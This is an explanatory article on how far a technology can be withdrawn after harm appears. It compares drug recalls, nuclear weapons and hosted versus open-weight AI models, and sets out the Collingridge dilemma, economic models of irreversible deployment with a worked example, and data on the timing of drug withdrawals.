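# Reversing a deployed technology after harm appears: drug recalls, nuclear weapons and AI systems

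## What it means to reverse a technology

Reversing a technology means ending its use after it has spread and, as far as possible, undoing its effects. How far people can do this depends heavily on the technology. If a medicine proves dangerous, its maker can stop shipping it and pharmacists can take the remaining tablets off their shelves. Nobody can withdraw the knowledge of how to build a nuclear bomb in this way. A government that dismantled every warhead it owned would still employ physicists able to build more, and the principles would remain in textbooks, archives and the laboratories of other countries.

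Artificial intelligence (AI) falls between these cases because a developer's ability to withdraw a system depends largely on how it was released. A company can switch off an AI system that runs on its own computers, but it can do very little about one whose files thousands of strangers have copied. One common policy proposal is to release powerful AI gradually and withdraw it if something goes wrong, which assumes that withdrawal works.

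### Withdrawal, recall and related terms

Regulators use some key words differently from ordinary speech. Under the definition in the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *What does 'recall' mean?*, a firm carries out a recall when it removes or corrects a product that the agency considers unlawful and against which it would take legal action. According to the FDA's *Recalls Background and Definitions*, the firm may act on its own initiative or because the agency requests or orders it. The product can stay where it is, since FDA guidance counts relabelling, repair and the monitoring of patients as "correction". In the same guidance, a "market withdrawal" covers minor violations and routine matters such as stock rotation, whereas newspapers use "withdrawal" for pulling a deadly drug.

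A plainer set of terms describes what physically happens to the product. *Withdrawal* means ending further supply, whether the maker chooses to or an authority orders it. *Recall* means retrieving or disabling the units that customers already have. Either can happen without the other. A carmaker may stop selling a model but leave existing cars on the road, or it may call cars in to replace a faulty part and keep selling the repaired design. *Rollback* means that the operator of a running system, such as software, returns to an earlier version or switches the new one off. A *phase-out* is a scheduled end to the production and use of a whole class of product, such as a family of refrigerant gases.

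*Staged deployment* comes before any of these. The developer releases a product to increasingly large groups of users and decides between stages whether to proceed, hold or pull back. If pulling back does not work for a given product, the stages offer much less protection than they seem to.

### Two ways to release an AI model

Withdrawing or recalling an AI system usually means withdrawing or recalling a file. A current AI model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. What it does depends on numbers called *weights*, often many billions of them. To set the weights, the developer starts from more or less arbitrary values, runs the model on enormous quantities of text or other data, and has a program adjust the numbers a little after each error. This process, called training, is expensive for the largest models, but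 the resulting weights are ordinary data and cheap to copy. Anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

A *hosted model* stays on computers that its provider controls. Users send requests over a network and receive answers, but never the weights. The provider can refuse particular customers, and can replace the model or shut the service down for every user at once.

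An *open-weight model* has weights that anyone can download, copy and modify. Publishing the weights lets researchers study the model's internals, and lets a hospital or bank run the model without sending confidential records to another company. But the publisher can't shut off copies that others have downloaded. Someone with a copy can also train it further, perhaps to remove safeguards, and share the altered version.

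For the purposes of recall, hosted and open-weight models differ in who holds the weights. If a thief copies a hosted model's weights and posts them publicly, it becomes in effect an open-weight model, and the provider cannot undo this.

### Supply, copies, know-how and harm

An authority that wants to reverse a technology may have to deal with its supply, the copies already in use, the know-how behind it, and the harm already done. Supply is usually the easiest, since makers tend to be few and easy to find. Copies already in use are harder because they are in other people's hands. Know-how is harder still, though it may be less permanent than it looks, because part of it is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and from each other, which documents do not fully convey.

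The first step, ending supply, can achieve little alone, as a case from New England shows. In the late 1960s and 1970s, pipes with a plastic lining made using the solvent perchlorethylene were installed in over 700 miles of the region's water system. In 1976 investigators discovered that the solvent was leaching into the drinking water. Ending the supply of new pipe did not remove the pipe already in the ground or the solvent in the water. According to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a large collection of case studies on health and environmental hazards, the contamination still required continuous remediation decades later.

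The table gives first expectations for four technologies. They are guesses from the nature of each product, and evidence may overturn them.

| | Drug | Nuclear weapon | Hosted AI model | Open-weight AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone stop supply? | Yes | Yes, if the state that builds it agrees | Yes, the provider can | Only in part: others can share their copies |
| Can anyone retrieve or disable existing copies? | Mostly, until patients take them | Yes, if the owner agrees | Yes, unless the weights have leaked | No |
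| Can anyone remove the know-how? | No, but this seldom matters | No | No | No |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Rarely | No | Depends on the harm | Depends on the harm |

Some entries rest on assumptions that could easily be wrong. The "no" for nuclear know-how is correct only if skills survive when nobody uses them. The "yes" for hosted models requires that the provider wants to act, or that somebody can make it act, and that customers do not depend on the model so heavily that switching it off would itself do serious damage.

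### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known statement of that last worry comes from outside AI, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out the two conditions he began from. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must be able to change the technology to prevent them. The two conditions tend not to hold at the same time. The information problem is that while a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. The power problem is that once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", a 1980 passage quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018).

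Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered its design or use, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the social changes. Decades later the problems were well known, but so much else depended on the car that it was hard to change.

This rigidity comes from *entrenchment*, the growth of dependence, investment and interests that makes a technology hard to remove. Entrenchment is partly technical. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, describe technologies that come to depend on one another until each continues along a fixed path. It is also political. The environmental lawyer Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, points out that an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and to go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread across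 everyone. The beneficiaries therefore have a reason to organise early, when the people harmed may not yet know about the harm.

Forecasts can also entrench a technology, through what Collingridge called the hedging circle. In his example, energy planners fear shortages, so they assume generous growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply by using more. Demand then grows as forecast, the planners appear to have been right, and smaller or more efficient alternatives look like the risky choice.

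Collingridge argued that people make decisions about new technologies under ignorance, meaning that they cannot list all the possible outcomes. He distinguished this from risk, where they can list the outcomes and attach probabilities to them. He therefore did not think better prediction would solve the problem. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people make progress by finding and correcting errors, he recommended choosing technologies that stay *corrigible*, or correctable. A decision is corrigible when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does little damage before they correct it. He called the cost of applying the remedy the "control cost".

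Collingridge therefore advised choosing the option with low fixed costs when the control cost is unknown, because less money is lost if the choice proves wrong. He also advised keeping several technical options open and being wary of projects with long lead times, very large units, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure. Genus and Stirling report that he found these features in nuclear power, high-rise system building, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. He accepted that flexibility can cost more, since many small units may lose the economies of scale that one large unit offers.

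By this standard, a hosted AI model with a working earlier version to fall back on looks about as easy to correct as any technology, at least until customers have built their businesses around it. Publishing the model's weights may have other merits, but it immediately removes most of the ability to correct it.

### Ignored warnings and partial control

The information half of the dilemma has attracted the most criticism, because in many well-documented disasters somebody knew of the harm early. In the Japanese town of Minamata, people who ate fish from the bay developed severe and sometimes fatal neurological illness. Officials identified the disease in 1956 and attributed it to effluent from a factory of the chemical company Chisso, but the government did not stop the discharge or prohibit eating the fish. In 1968 Chisso ended the process that produced the methylmercury, and the government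 conceded only then that methylmercury was the cause. The European Environment Agency reviewed this and eight other historical hazards and concluded that there had been "more than sufficient evidence for much earlier action".

The agency's editors mostly picked cases in which the harm proved real, so the collection can't show how often a similar warning comes to nothing. They tried to fill this gap with a chapter in which Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms. Hansen and Tickner found only four in which a government had regulated a risk that turned out not to justify it: the US swine flu of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and southern leaf corn blight. But that count leaves out some cases that scientists had not yet settled and others in which no government had acted, and those also matter to someone deciding whether to trust an early warning.

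Parson objects to the power half of the dilemma. He thinks the record of environmental and safety regulation since the 1970s refutes the dilemma in its extreme form, in which control always comes too early or too late. New machines often do harm in familiar ways, such as by emitting a known pollutant, so regulators can anticipate the harm without understanding everything about the machine. In civil aviation and nuclear power, knowledge of rare accidents was poor, but a small number of competent operators and layers of redundant protection made up for it. For ordinary pollution, regulation usually lags and then catches up. Parson counts this as success only if the delay doesn't allow sudden or irreversible damage to nature.

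His list of hard cases includes harms caused by newly discovered mechanisms, harms that depend mainly on how people choose to use a technology, and technologies too loosely defined for a rule to target well. He puts artificial intelligence in the last group.

Croy agrees that correctability is valuable but doubts that Collingridge can achieve it without prediction. Correctability costs money, and a developer has to decide how much to spend on it. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, for the same reason that nobody foresaw the pollution. Croy answers that knowledge comes in degrees. The consequences of an electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908, and most technologies are somewhere in between. He would settle for making sure that some of the alternatives under development are correctable, and he accepts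 that a less flexible approach may be reasonable when the need is urgent, as in the search for an AIDS treatment.

Liebert and Schmidt point out that Collingridge never specified what counts as "early" or "late". They also warn that Collingridge's dilemma can encourage what they call control pessimism, the belief that society cannot deliberately shape technology at all.

Collingridge's defenders have decent answers to much of this criticism. He claimed that early knowledge is insufficient to *warrant* control, which can be true even if somebody raised the alarm. The dispute is then over how much evidence should trigger action, and economists add that waiting for more evidence can have value. Minamata also fits the power half of the dilemma rather well. Collingridge wrote at length about experts who depend on the interests they are supposed to scrutinise, and Genus and Stirling complain that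 people who cite the dilemma mostly skip this part of his work, along with his remedies. Even the critics recommend something similar to those remedies. One of the European Environment Agency's twelve lessons is to promote diverse and adaptable technologies, so that surprises do less harm.

Late control of a technology is sometimes possible, but it becomes harder as the technology becomes entrenched, and it cannot undo irreversible damage. This weaker version of the dilemma still holds, though the extreme version seems hard to defend given the preceding discussion.

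### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on how difficult and expensive it is to reverse a technology, and they differ a good deal in what they can settle. Economic models can work out when releasing a technology early is better than waiting, given assumptions about harm and the cost of reversal, but they can't show that those assumptions hold. Statistics on drug withdrawals show how often drugs are withdrawn and how long it takes, but in a system where regulators have real authority. Histories of single drugs show who acted and who stalled, though a famous case may be unusual. The phase-outs of ozone-depleting gases and leaded petrol, and the record of chemical and nuclear disarmament, show what governments have managed together, but not what would have happened if they hadn't tried.

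The AI record is much shorter. Developers have taken some hosted models out of service, and these cases show what a provider can do when it wants to or has to. Laws show who may order a withdrawal, but they are weaker evidence than an order that someone obeyed. For open-weight models, researchers can count downloads and test altered copies, so they can check the most pessimistic column of the table fairly directly. Staged releases show which problems early users ran into and which appeared only after the wider launch.

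## Economic models of deploying before the harms are known

Croy's complaint about Collingridge was that a developer can't tell how much to spend on keeping a technology correctable. Economists had begun studying a version of that problem in land use a few years before Collingridge wrote. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered developing a natural area that nobody could later restore. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, had in mind a ring road around Paris and the public forests in its path.

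They argue, roughly, that a planner will build the road too often if she averages her guesses about how much people will value the forest in twenty years and compares that average with the road's benefit. This is true even if she is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about average outcomes. The averaging leaves out whether she can act on what she learns later. If she keeps the forest and learns that few people care about it, she can still build the road, but if she has already built the road, learning that the forest was precious is no use to her.

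The OECD defines *quasi-option value* as the value of the information that a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the future is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible, and the decision-maker can learn something during the delay.

### A worked example

In a two-period model, a technology is safe with probability 0.8 and harmful with probability 0.2. Each period of use brings a benefit of 10 if the technology is safe and a loss of 30 if it is harmful. The planner learns whether it is safe at the end of the first period, and she counts both periods equally.

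Deploying for one period without knowing whether the technology is safe is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. If the planner deploys at once and can withdraw, she gets that 2 in the first period. In the second, she keeps the technology only if it is safe, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, so her expected total is 10. This assumes that withdrawing ends supply, recalls every copy in use and stops the harm. Even then, the 10 includes a one-in-five chance of losing 30 in the first period, which she can't recover by withdrawing.

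If she waits, and the truth emerges without anyone using the technology, she gets nothing in the first period and 8 in the second. If she deploys and can't reverse the decision, she gets 2 in each period, for a total of 4. Deploying at once is therefore worth 2 more than waiting if withdrawal works, but 4 less if it doesn't.

A planner who ignored the fact that she would learn more later would make the wrong choice in the irreversible case. She would value waiting at only 2, the expected value of deploying one period late with no new information, so she would deploy immediately for 4. The quasi-option value is 6, the difference between the true value of waiting (8) and her estimate (2). If she ignored learning, she would deploy irreversibly whenever the chance of harm was below one in four, but once learning is included, waiting is better whenever that chance is above one in seven.

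This preference for waiting holds fairly widely, including wherever more flexibility makes information more valuable. But *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* describes how it can fail when people are very unwilling to trade well-being in one period for well-being in another.

A bigger problem is that people may not learn whether a technology is harmful unless somebody uses it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, used the term "independent learning" for an assumption in Fisher's earlier work with Arrow, that information arrives with time whether or not development goes ahead. That assumption may be reasonable for a forest but is less so for a product whose side effects appear only in users. If learning requires use, a planner who waits learns nothing by the second period, and her total falls from 8 to 2.

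She could instead run a pilot, the smallest kind of staged deployment. Suppose she gives the technology to 10% of users, who can't give it up afterwards. Their experience reveals whether it is harmful. The first period is worth a tenth of 2, or 0.2. In the second period she deploys to everyone if the technology is safe, for an expected 8. If it is harmful, the pilot users go on suffering, for an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.1 × 30 = 0.6. The total is 7.6, nearly as good as learning the truth without deploying.

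That figure holds only if the harm stays inside the pilot. If a harmful technology instead spreads to full scale, perhaps because users copy and share it, the expected second-period cost is 6 and the total drops to 2.2.

| Policy | How the truth emerges | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy, able to withdraw | With time or through use | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Wait | With time | 0 | 8 | 8 |
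| Deploy irreversibly | With time or through use | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wait | Only through use | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Pilot on 10%, harm contained | Only through use | 0.2 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| Pilot on 10%, harm spreads | Only through use | 0.2 | 2 | 2.2 |

The planner learns as much from the leaky pilot as from the contained one, but she can't act on what she learns. The leaky pilot is worse than irreversible deployment to everyone, because she has the same exposure to harm in the second period and gave up most of the benefit in the first. With these numbers, a pilot is better than immediate deployment only if the chance of a leak is below two in three.

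### When evidence comes with time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) applied similar logic to a whole economy adopting a technology like generative AI. They found that adoption should typically start slowly and speed up later.

Each sector in their model either keeps an old technology or switches to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Sectors that adopted it would then do better to switch back, but each has some chance of being unable to. They suggest, for example, that schools may be unable to give up large language models (the systems behind AI chatbots) even after it becomes clear that students are learning less.

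Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster, if one is coming, arrives at random at a fixed average rate, regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology. Each year without a disaster therefore makes the planner more confident that none is coming. In their numerical illustration, she starts out believing there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and that, if so, it would take 20 years on average to arrive. By their updating rule, her estimate of that chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40.

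She switches a sector to the new technology when

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g) − (α − δ)N/(ρ − h)]

The left-hand side is the immediate gain. N and O are the current qualities of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The right-hand side is the expected loss from getting stuck with the new technology. Its first three terms are the believed probability that a disaster will ever come (μ), the rate at which it would then arrive (λ), and the chance that the sector can't switch back (η). The bracket is the long-run value of returning to the old technology, minus the value of being stuck with the new one and its damage δ. The discount rate is ρ. The old technology grows at rate g and the new one at rate h.

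If every sector could switch back, η would be zero, making the right-hand side zero. The planner would then adopt the new technology as soon as it was better than the old one, for the same reason that 10 beats 8 in the worked example.

The formula also helps explain the model's oddest result, that a faster-growing technology should eventually spread more slowly if its potential damage is large. Damage grows along with capability, so the loss from being stuck becomes enormous as h approaches ρ. A short delay gives up relatively little, because so much of the benefit lies in the distant future. In the illustration, half of the adopting sectors get stuck and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 if it grows 1.8 points faster. By the condition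 above, the first sectors still switch sooner in the faster case, after about 9 years rather than 18.

I would be misleading to treat these durations as forecasts.

The new technology starts out no better than the old one, so the planner gives up very little by waiting in the early years. If the damage is small relative to the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead. Acemoglu and Lensman also stress how uncertain the parameters are.

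Private firms would adopt the technology faster than the planner, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. For example, a social media platform could profit from AI-made disinformation that would be disastrous for a democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax set separately for each sector could correct both problems. If such a tax is too hard to implement, a government can still improve the outcome by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough.

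### When evidence comes only from use

In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) objects to "lab learning", his term for the idea that time alone brings knowledge. Laboratory tests may work for a drug or a building material, but he doubts they can reveal how millions of people will change their behaviour. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary from *Economic Policy*, the journal that published his paper, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without deployment.

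Gans's 2024 draft uses two periods, like the worked example. It sets the chance of detecting harm in the first period equal to the share of adoption. Gans then compares a planner who can learn with one who can't. In his terms, an optimist expects the technology to do more good than harm on average, and a pessimist expects the reverse.

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
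| Learning requires use | Adopt more at first | Optimists adopt less, pessimists may adopt more |
| Learning comes with time | No change | Optimists adopt less, pessimists don't change |

The bottom-right case is close to Acemoglu and Lensman's, and Gans agrees with them that it favours delay. He disagrees with them most about the top-left case. With the worked example's payoffs, a planner who can't learn should adopt only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If full use reveals whether the technology is harmful and withdrawal works, she should adopt if the chance is below 40%, because what she learns can outweigh an expected loss in the first period.

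The disagreement over speed comes mostly from different assumptions about whether people can reverse adoption and whether learning about harms requires use. Neither question is a matter of economic theory, and the answers probably differ from harm to harm. For example, engineers can test in advance whether an AI model gives dangerous chemical instructions, but they will have more trouble testing how it affects a generation of schoolchildren.

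Gans's assumption about detection makes small pilots much less valuable. Let x be the share of users in the first period, and suppose these users can't give the technology up but the harm is confined to them. With the worked example's numbers, his payoffs give a total of 2 + 8x − 6x². A 10% pilot is then worth only 2.74, rather than 7.6, because it has only a 10% chance of detecting the harm. The total is highest, at about 4.67, when the first release goes to two-thirds of users, which is too many for a pilot in the usual sense.

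That seems to conflict with *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), an article for general readers that recommends small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage. Both can be right if experimenters look much harder for harm than ordinary users would. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how a single company should adopt AI, contains a similar distinction. A well-designed pilot can teach a company a lot without running at production scale, while early full deployment may teach it little that carries over to later systems. But the company is learning how to use AI profitably, and it has less reason to look for harm to outsiders.

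### When the firm knows more than the regulator

The planners in these models observe all the available information. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), the regulator instead depends on a firm that learns privately as it scales the technology up. The firm wants to scale at least as far as the regulator would want with the same information. The regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn, how fast, or whether it will learn anything, so she looks for the rule that does best in the worst case.

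Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator can achieve this by charging a fixed entry fee, leaving development untaxed up to a set level, and prohibiting it beyond that level. Below the limit, the firm can still react to bad news. If it stops voluntarily, the regulator would have wanted to stop too, because she is more cautious than the firm. A tax that rose with each step could make the firm stop to avoid the tax rather than because of bad news.

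The hard limit addresses what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, where the firm is confident enough to continue but the regulator, with the same information, would not be. Without a limit, the worst case is a long run of uneventful progress in which each stretch without a disaster makes the firm just hopeful enough to take the next step. If the technology is harmful, the eventual loss can be arbitrarily large. A constant tax on each unit of development doesn't prevent this. Koh and Sanguanmoo think this pattern is natural for rare and extreme harms, such as a pandemic from engineered organisms or a market crash from a new financial product.

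Their rule differs from the other two on speed. It lets the firm go as fast as it likes up to a limit, then makes it stop until the regulator herself has learned enough to move the limit. The limit also stops a firm that has excellent reasons for confidence, because the regulator can't tell strong optimism from weak. A regulator who knows a fair amount about how the firm learns might do better than this worst-case rule.

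They also treat development as irreversible because "once we have learnt to build bombs, we will always know how to". That claim about know-how doesn't settle whether anyone can stop a particular product. A provider that can switch off a hosted model has an option that the firm in their analysis lacks.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning, so evidence can come from use, the passage of time, or both. For example, some side effects may appear only after enough people have used a technology for long enough. The rule that performs best in the worst case becomes an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale up by each date that changes as the regulator receives news.

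They show that, among the rules with this guarantee, only the speed limit would never give a regulator reason to switch to a better rule partway through. This matters because a regulator may lose the incentive to carry out an earlier plan as the technology spreads, a formal analogue of Collingridge's power problem. They add that the model can include time spent developing safeguards. But the firm still can't scale back down, so the speed limit is a substitute for withdrawal and doesn't help with carrying one out.

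### Late evidence and rival developers

These results assume that somebody notices the harm in time. In the worked example, suppose that the planner can withdraw the technology but that, if it is harmful, she finds out by the end of the first period only with probability q. Her total becomes 4 + 6q, which is 10, as before, if detection is certain. If there is no chance of tracing the harm to the technology in time, her total is 4, the same as if withdrawal were impossible.

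Acemoglu and Lensman, like Gans, treat a lack of observed harm as evidence that a technology is safe. This is reasonable if harms appear at a steady rate or in proportion to use, but it is much weaker evidence if harms take a long time to appear. Gans also assumes in his main model that there are no false alarms, so his planner never withdraws a safe technology.

The models also assume that one authority has a good deal of control. Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator can stop the firm completely, and nobody else carries on with the same technology. If a rival would bring a harmful version to full scale in the second period whatever the planner did, the planner's total from waiting would fall from 8 to 2, even if the truth emerged with time. Deploying irreversibly would still give her 4, so she would have a reason to deploy too. Competition can also favor irreversible deployment without spreading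 any harm. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* treats competition as a cost that the company subtracts from the value of waiting, and in the worked example a cost above 4 would make irreversible deployment the better choice.

Fudenberg and Koh wrote *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for developers to slow the advance of the most capable systems. The paper models two rival firms that each choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

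The firms race when that risk is low, but when it is high, each prefers to pace itself because it would lose too much in a disaster. In between, each firm does what it expects the other to do, so they may either race or hold back. Restraint is more likely when safety progress is faster and firms are more patient. It is less likely when a firm can hide its progress for a while, because the firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

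In Fudenberg and Koh's model, competition doesn't defeat every attempt to go slowly, but the firms already know how the risk depends on capability, so they aren't waiting to find out whether the technology is harmful. They cite a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues in which rivals race to implement a risky technology and can learn by waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's own model, firms can pause but can't reduce the capability they have already built, so if they pause after going too far, the danger continues until safety research catches up.

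## How often and how fast harmful drugs are withdrawn

Prescription drugs fit these economic models better than most technologies. In each country, a single regulator usually decides whether a company may sell a new drug, and it can later reverse that decision. Regulators and doctors have also published records of withdrawals and suspected side effects for decades, so researchers can count how often drugs are withdrawn and how long it takes.

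### Trial phases and the rule of three

A new drug reaches patients through something close to staged deployment. In phase 1 trials, researchers typically give it to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to see what dose they tolerate. Phase 2 trials usually involve up to a few hundred patients with the disease, and phase 3 trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The FDA has traditionally required at least two adequate and well-controlled trials before approval. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* points out that the agency's faster approval routes often allow fewer and shorter trials. After approval, anyone with a prescription can take the drug, and doctors report suspected side effects.

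Testing before approval stops some harmful drugs. *Drug Development and the Use of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Cardiomyocytes* cites an analysis of 174 failures in 2013–2015 between phase 2 and the application for approval. Safety accounted for 24% of them and lack of efficacy for 52%.

But trials are small compared with the eventual market, and the *rule of three* gives a quick estimate of how common a missed harm could be. Suppose everyone who takes a drug has the same chance p of suffering some harm. The chance that n people all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if n people take the drug and none suffers the harm, the true rate may still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. At any higher rate, there would be no cases among n people less than one time in twenty.

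If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the drug could still cause it in 1 in 1,000 people. Among 20 million users, that would be 20,000 cases. The real number might be zero, but nobody can tell from the trial.

A drug trial's chance of detecting harm depends on the number of people in it rather than their share of eventual users. Gans assumed that a pilot on 10% of users would have a 10% chance of detecting harm. The 3,000 patients are only 0.015% of the 20 million, yet there is a 95% chance that at least one of them suffers a harm that affects 1 in 1,000. For a harm that affects 1 in 10,000, the chance is only 26%, and researchers would need about 30,000 patients to raise it to 95%. Even then, a single case may not be enough to reveal the harm. If the harm is a common condition, like a heart attack, researchers will notice it only by comparing rates between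 people who took the drug and people who didn't.

Companies rarely test a drug on that many people. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) covers 498 medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. The median number of people who had taken an ordinary medicine before approval was 1,787, so a harm affecting about 1 in 600 users could go unseen. For orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases, the median was 333, so a harm affecting about 1 in 110 could go unseen, though these drugs also have far fewer users. About half of the 498 medicines had been tested on fewer than 1,000 people before approval.

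Drug trials can also be too short to reveal harms that develop slowly. For drugs that treat long-term but non-life-threatening conditions, an international guideline recommends studying at least 1,000 patients, 300 of them for six months and 100 for a year. By the rule of three, a harm that takes a year to appear could affect 3% of patients without showing up in those 100.

The rule does not help if the trial ends before the harm appears. The EU approved ingenol mebutate, a gel for a skin condition, in 2012, after 1,165 people had used it for no more than three days each. Researchers later linked it to a higher incidence of skin cancer, and it left the market in 2020.

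Regulators therefore rely on evidence gathered after approval. The FDA required at least one follow-up study for 88% of the 110 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells or organisms) it approved between 2009 and 2012, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*.

### Delays after the first report

For *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016), Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson searched World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites, journals and textbooks for prescription medicines that makers or regulators had withdrawn over suspected side effects. They found 462, withdrawn between 1953 and 2013. Liver damage was the most common reason, at 18%, and a quarter of the withdrawals were associated with deaths.

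The median time from the first report of the side effect to the first withdrawal in any country was 6 years, and a quarter of the drugs took 15 years or more. Drugs launched after 1960 were withdrawn sooner, at a median of 3 years after the first report and 10 years after launch.

For more recent drugs, the first report of harm has tended to come sooner after launch, perhaps because monitoring has improved. But Onakpoya and colleagues found no consistent shortening of the time from that report to withdrawal among drugs launched after 1960. They also report that from 1985 onwards, over 80% of withdrawals came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half in the whole set. Some apparent improvement is likely even if nothing has changed, because a drug launched in 2005 could enter the review only if it was withdrawn within about eight years, so slow withdrawals of recent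 drugs are missing.

An earlier review by the same team, *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015), examined 95 drugs for which death was a documented reason for withdrawal. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 38% were withdrawn in at least one country within a year of the first reported death, 15% in the second year, and 47% after more than two years. This interval had not shortened over 60 years either.

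How quickly a drug is withdrawn seems to depend heavily on the kind of harm. When people died after taking normal doses, withdrawal came an average of 4 years after the first reported death, compared with 13 years when they died of overdoses. In the team's review of 25 withdrawn anti-obesity drugs, *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016), the median time from first report to first withdrawal was half a year for drugs that damaged the heart and 7 years for drugs that caused abuse or dependence. These groups are small, but both comparisons fit Parson's view that harms are harder to regulate when they depend on how people choose to use a technology. A regulator can respond to an overdose by blaming the user or asking doctors to prescribe more carefully, instead of withdrawing the drug.

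All these delays are measured to the first withdrawal in any country, which can make withdrawal look faster than it was for most patients. The anti-obesity review counts sibutramine as withdrawn in 2002, the same year as the first report, because Italy suspended it temporarily. Patients elsewhere in Europe and in the United States could get it until 2010. The delays also exclude harmful drugs that have never been withdrawn.

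### Differences between countries

Only 43 (9%) of the 462 products in the larger review were withdrawn in every country where they were sold, while 179 (39%) were withdrawn in just one. The 39% figure probably overstates how much countries disagreed, because it may include drugs that were sold in only one country. Onakpoya and colleagues had no data on where each drug had been approved.

Drugs that stayed on sale after several countries had acted are better evidence of disagreement. The 2015 review found 16 such drugs among its 95. One was metamizole, a painkiller that can destroy a patient's white blood cells. The first recorded death was in 1952, but no country withdrew the drug until Norway and Sweden did in 1974. Sweden brought it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999. India acted only in 2013, and other countries kept it on sale with a changed label.

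Regulators in wealthy countries disagree too. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) lists 166 drugs that left the US market between 1955 and 2026. The FDA banned 78 of them, and manufacturers stopped selling the other 88, sometimes for purely commercial reasons. Twenty-five of the 166, including 15 that the FDA banned, are still allowed in at least one EU country.

Some of these differences may be reasonable. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that a side effect may be more common in one population than another, or that the drug may be cheaper than its alternatives. But they also mention conflicts of interest, and some countries have little capacity to act. Excluding worldwide withdrawals, the 2016 review recorded 63 withdrawn products across 54 African countries and 309 across 50 European ones. It cites a World Health Organization finding that only 4% of African countries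 had even moderately developed systems for monitoring drug safety. *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* covers drugs that some governments officially list as essential even though others have withdrawn them.

### How many approved drugs are withdrawn

To estimate how likely a new drug is to be withdrawn, researchers need to follow every drug approved in some period, because reviews of withdrawn drugs leave out those that stayed on the market. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted 61 new or strengthened boxed warnings, the most serious kind on a US drug label, and 59 public safety announcements, but only 3 withdrawals. The median time from a drug's approval to the first of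 these events was 4.2 years.

Newer cohorts of drugs show a similar pattern. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) followed cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early, based on indirect evidence of benefit such as tumour shrinkage. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* covers US drugs for rare diseases.

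| Cohort | Drugs | With a later safety action | Withdrawn for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downing and colleagues: new US drugs, 2001–2010 | 222 | 32% | 3 |
| *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*: US, 1999–2018 | 214 | 69% | 0 |
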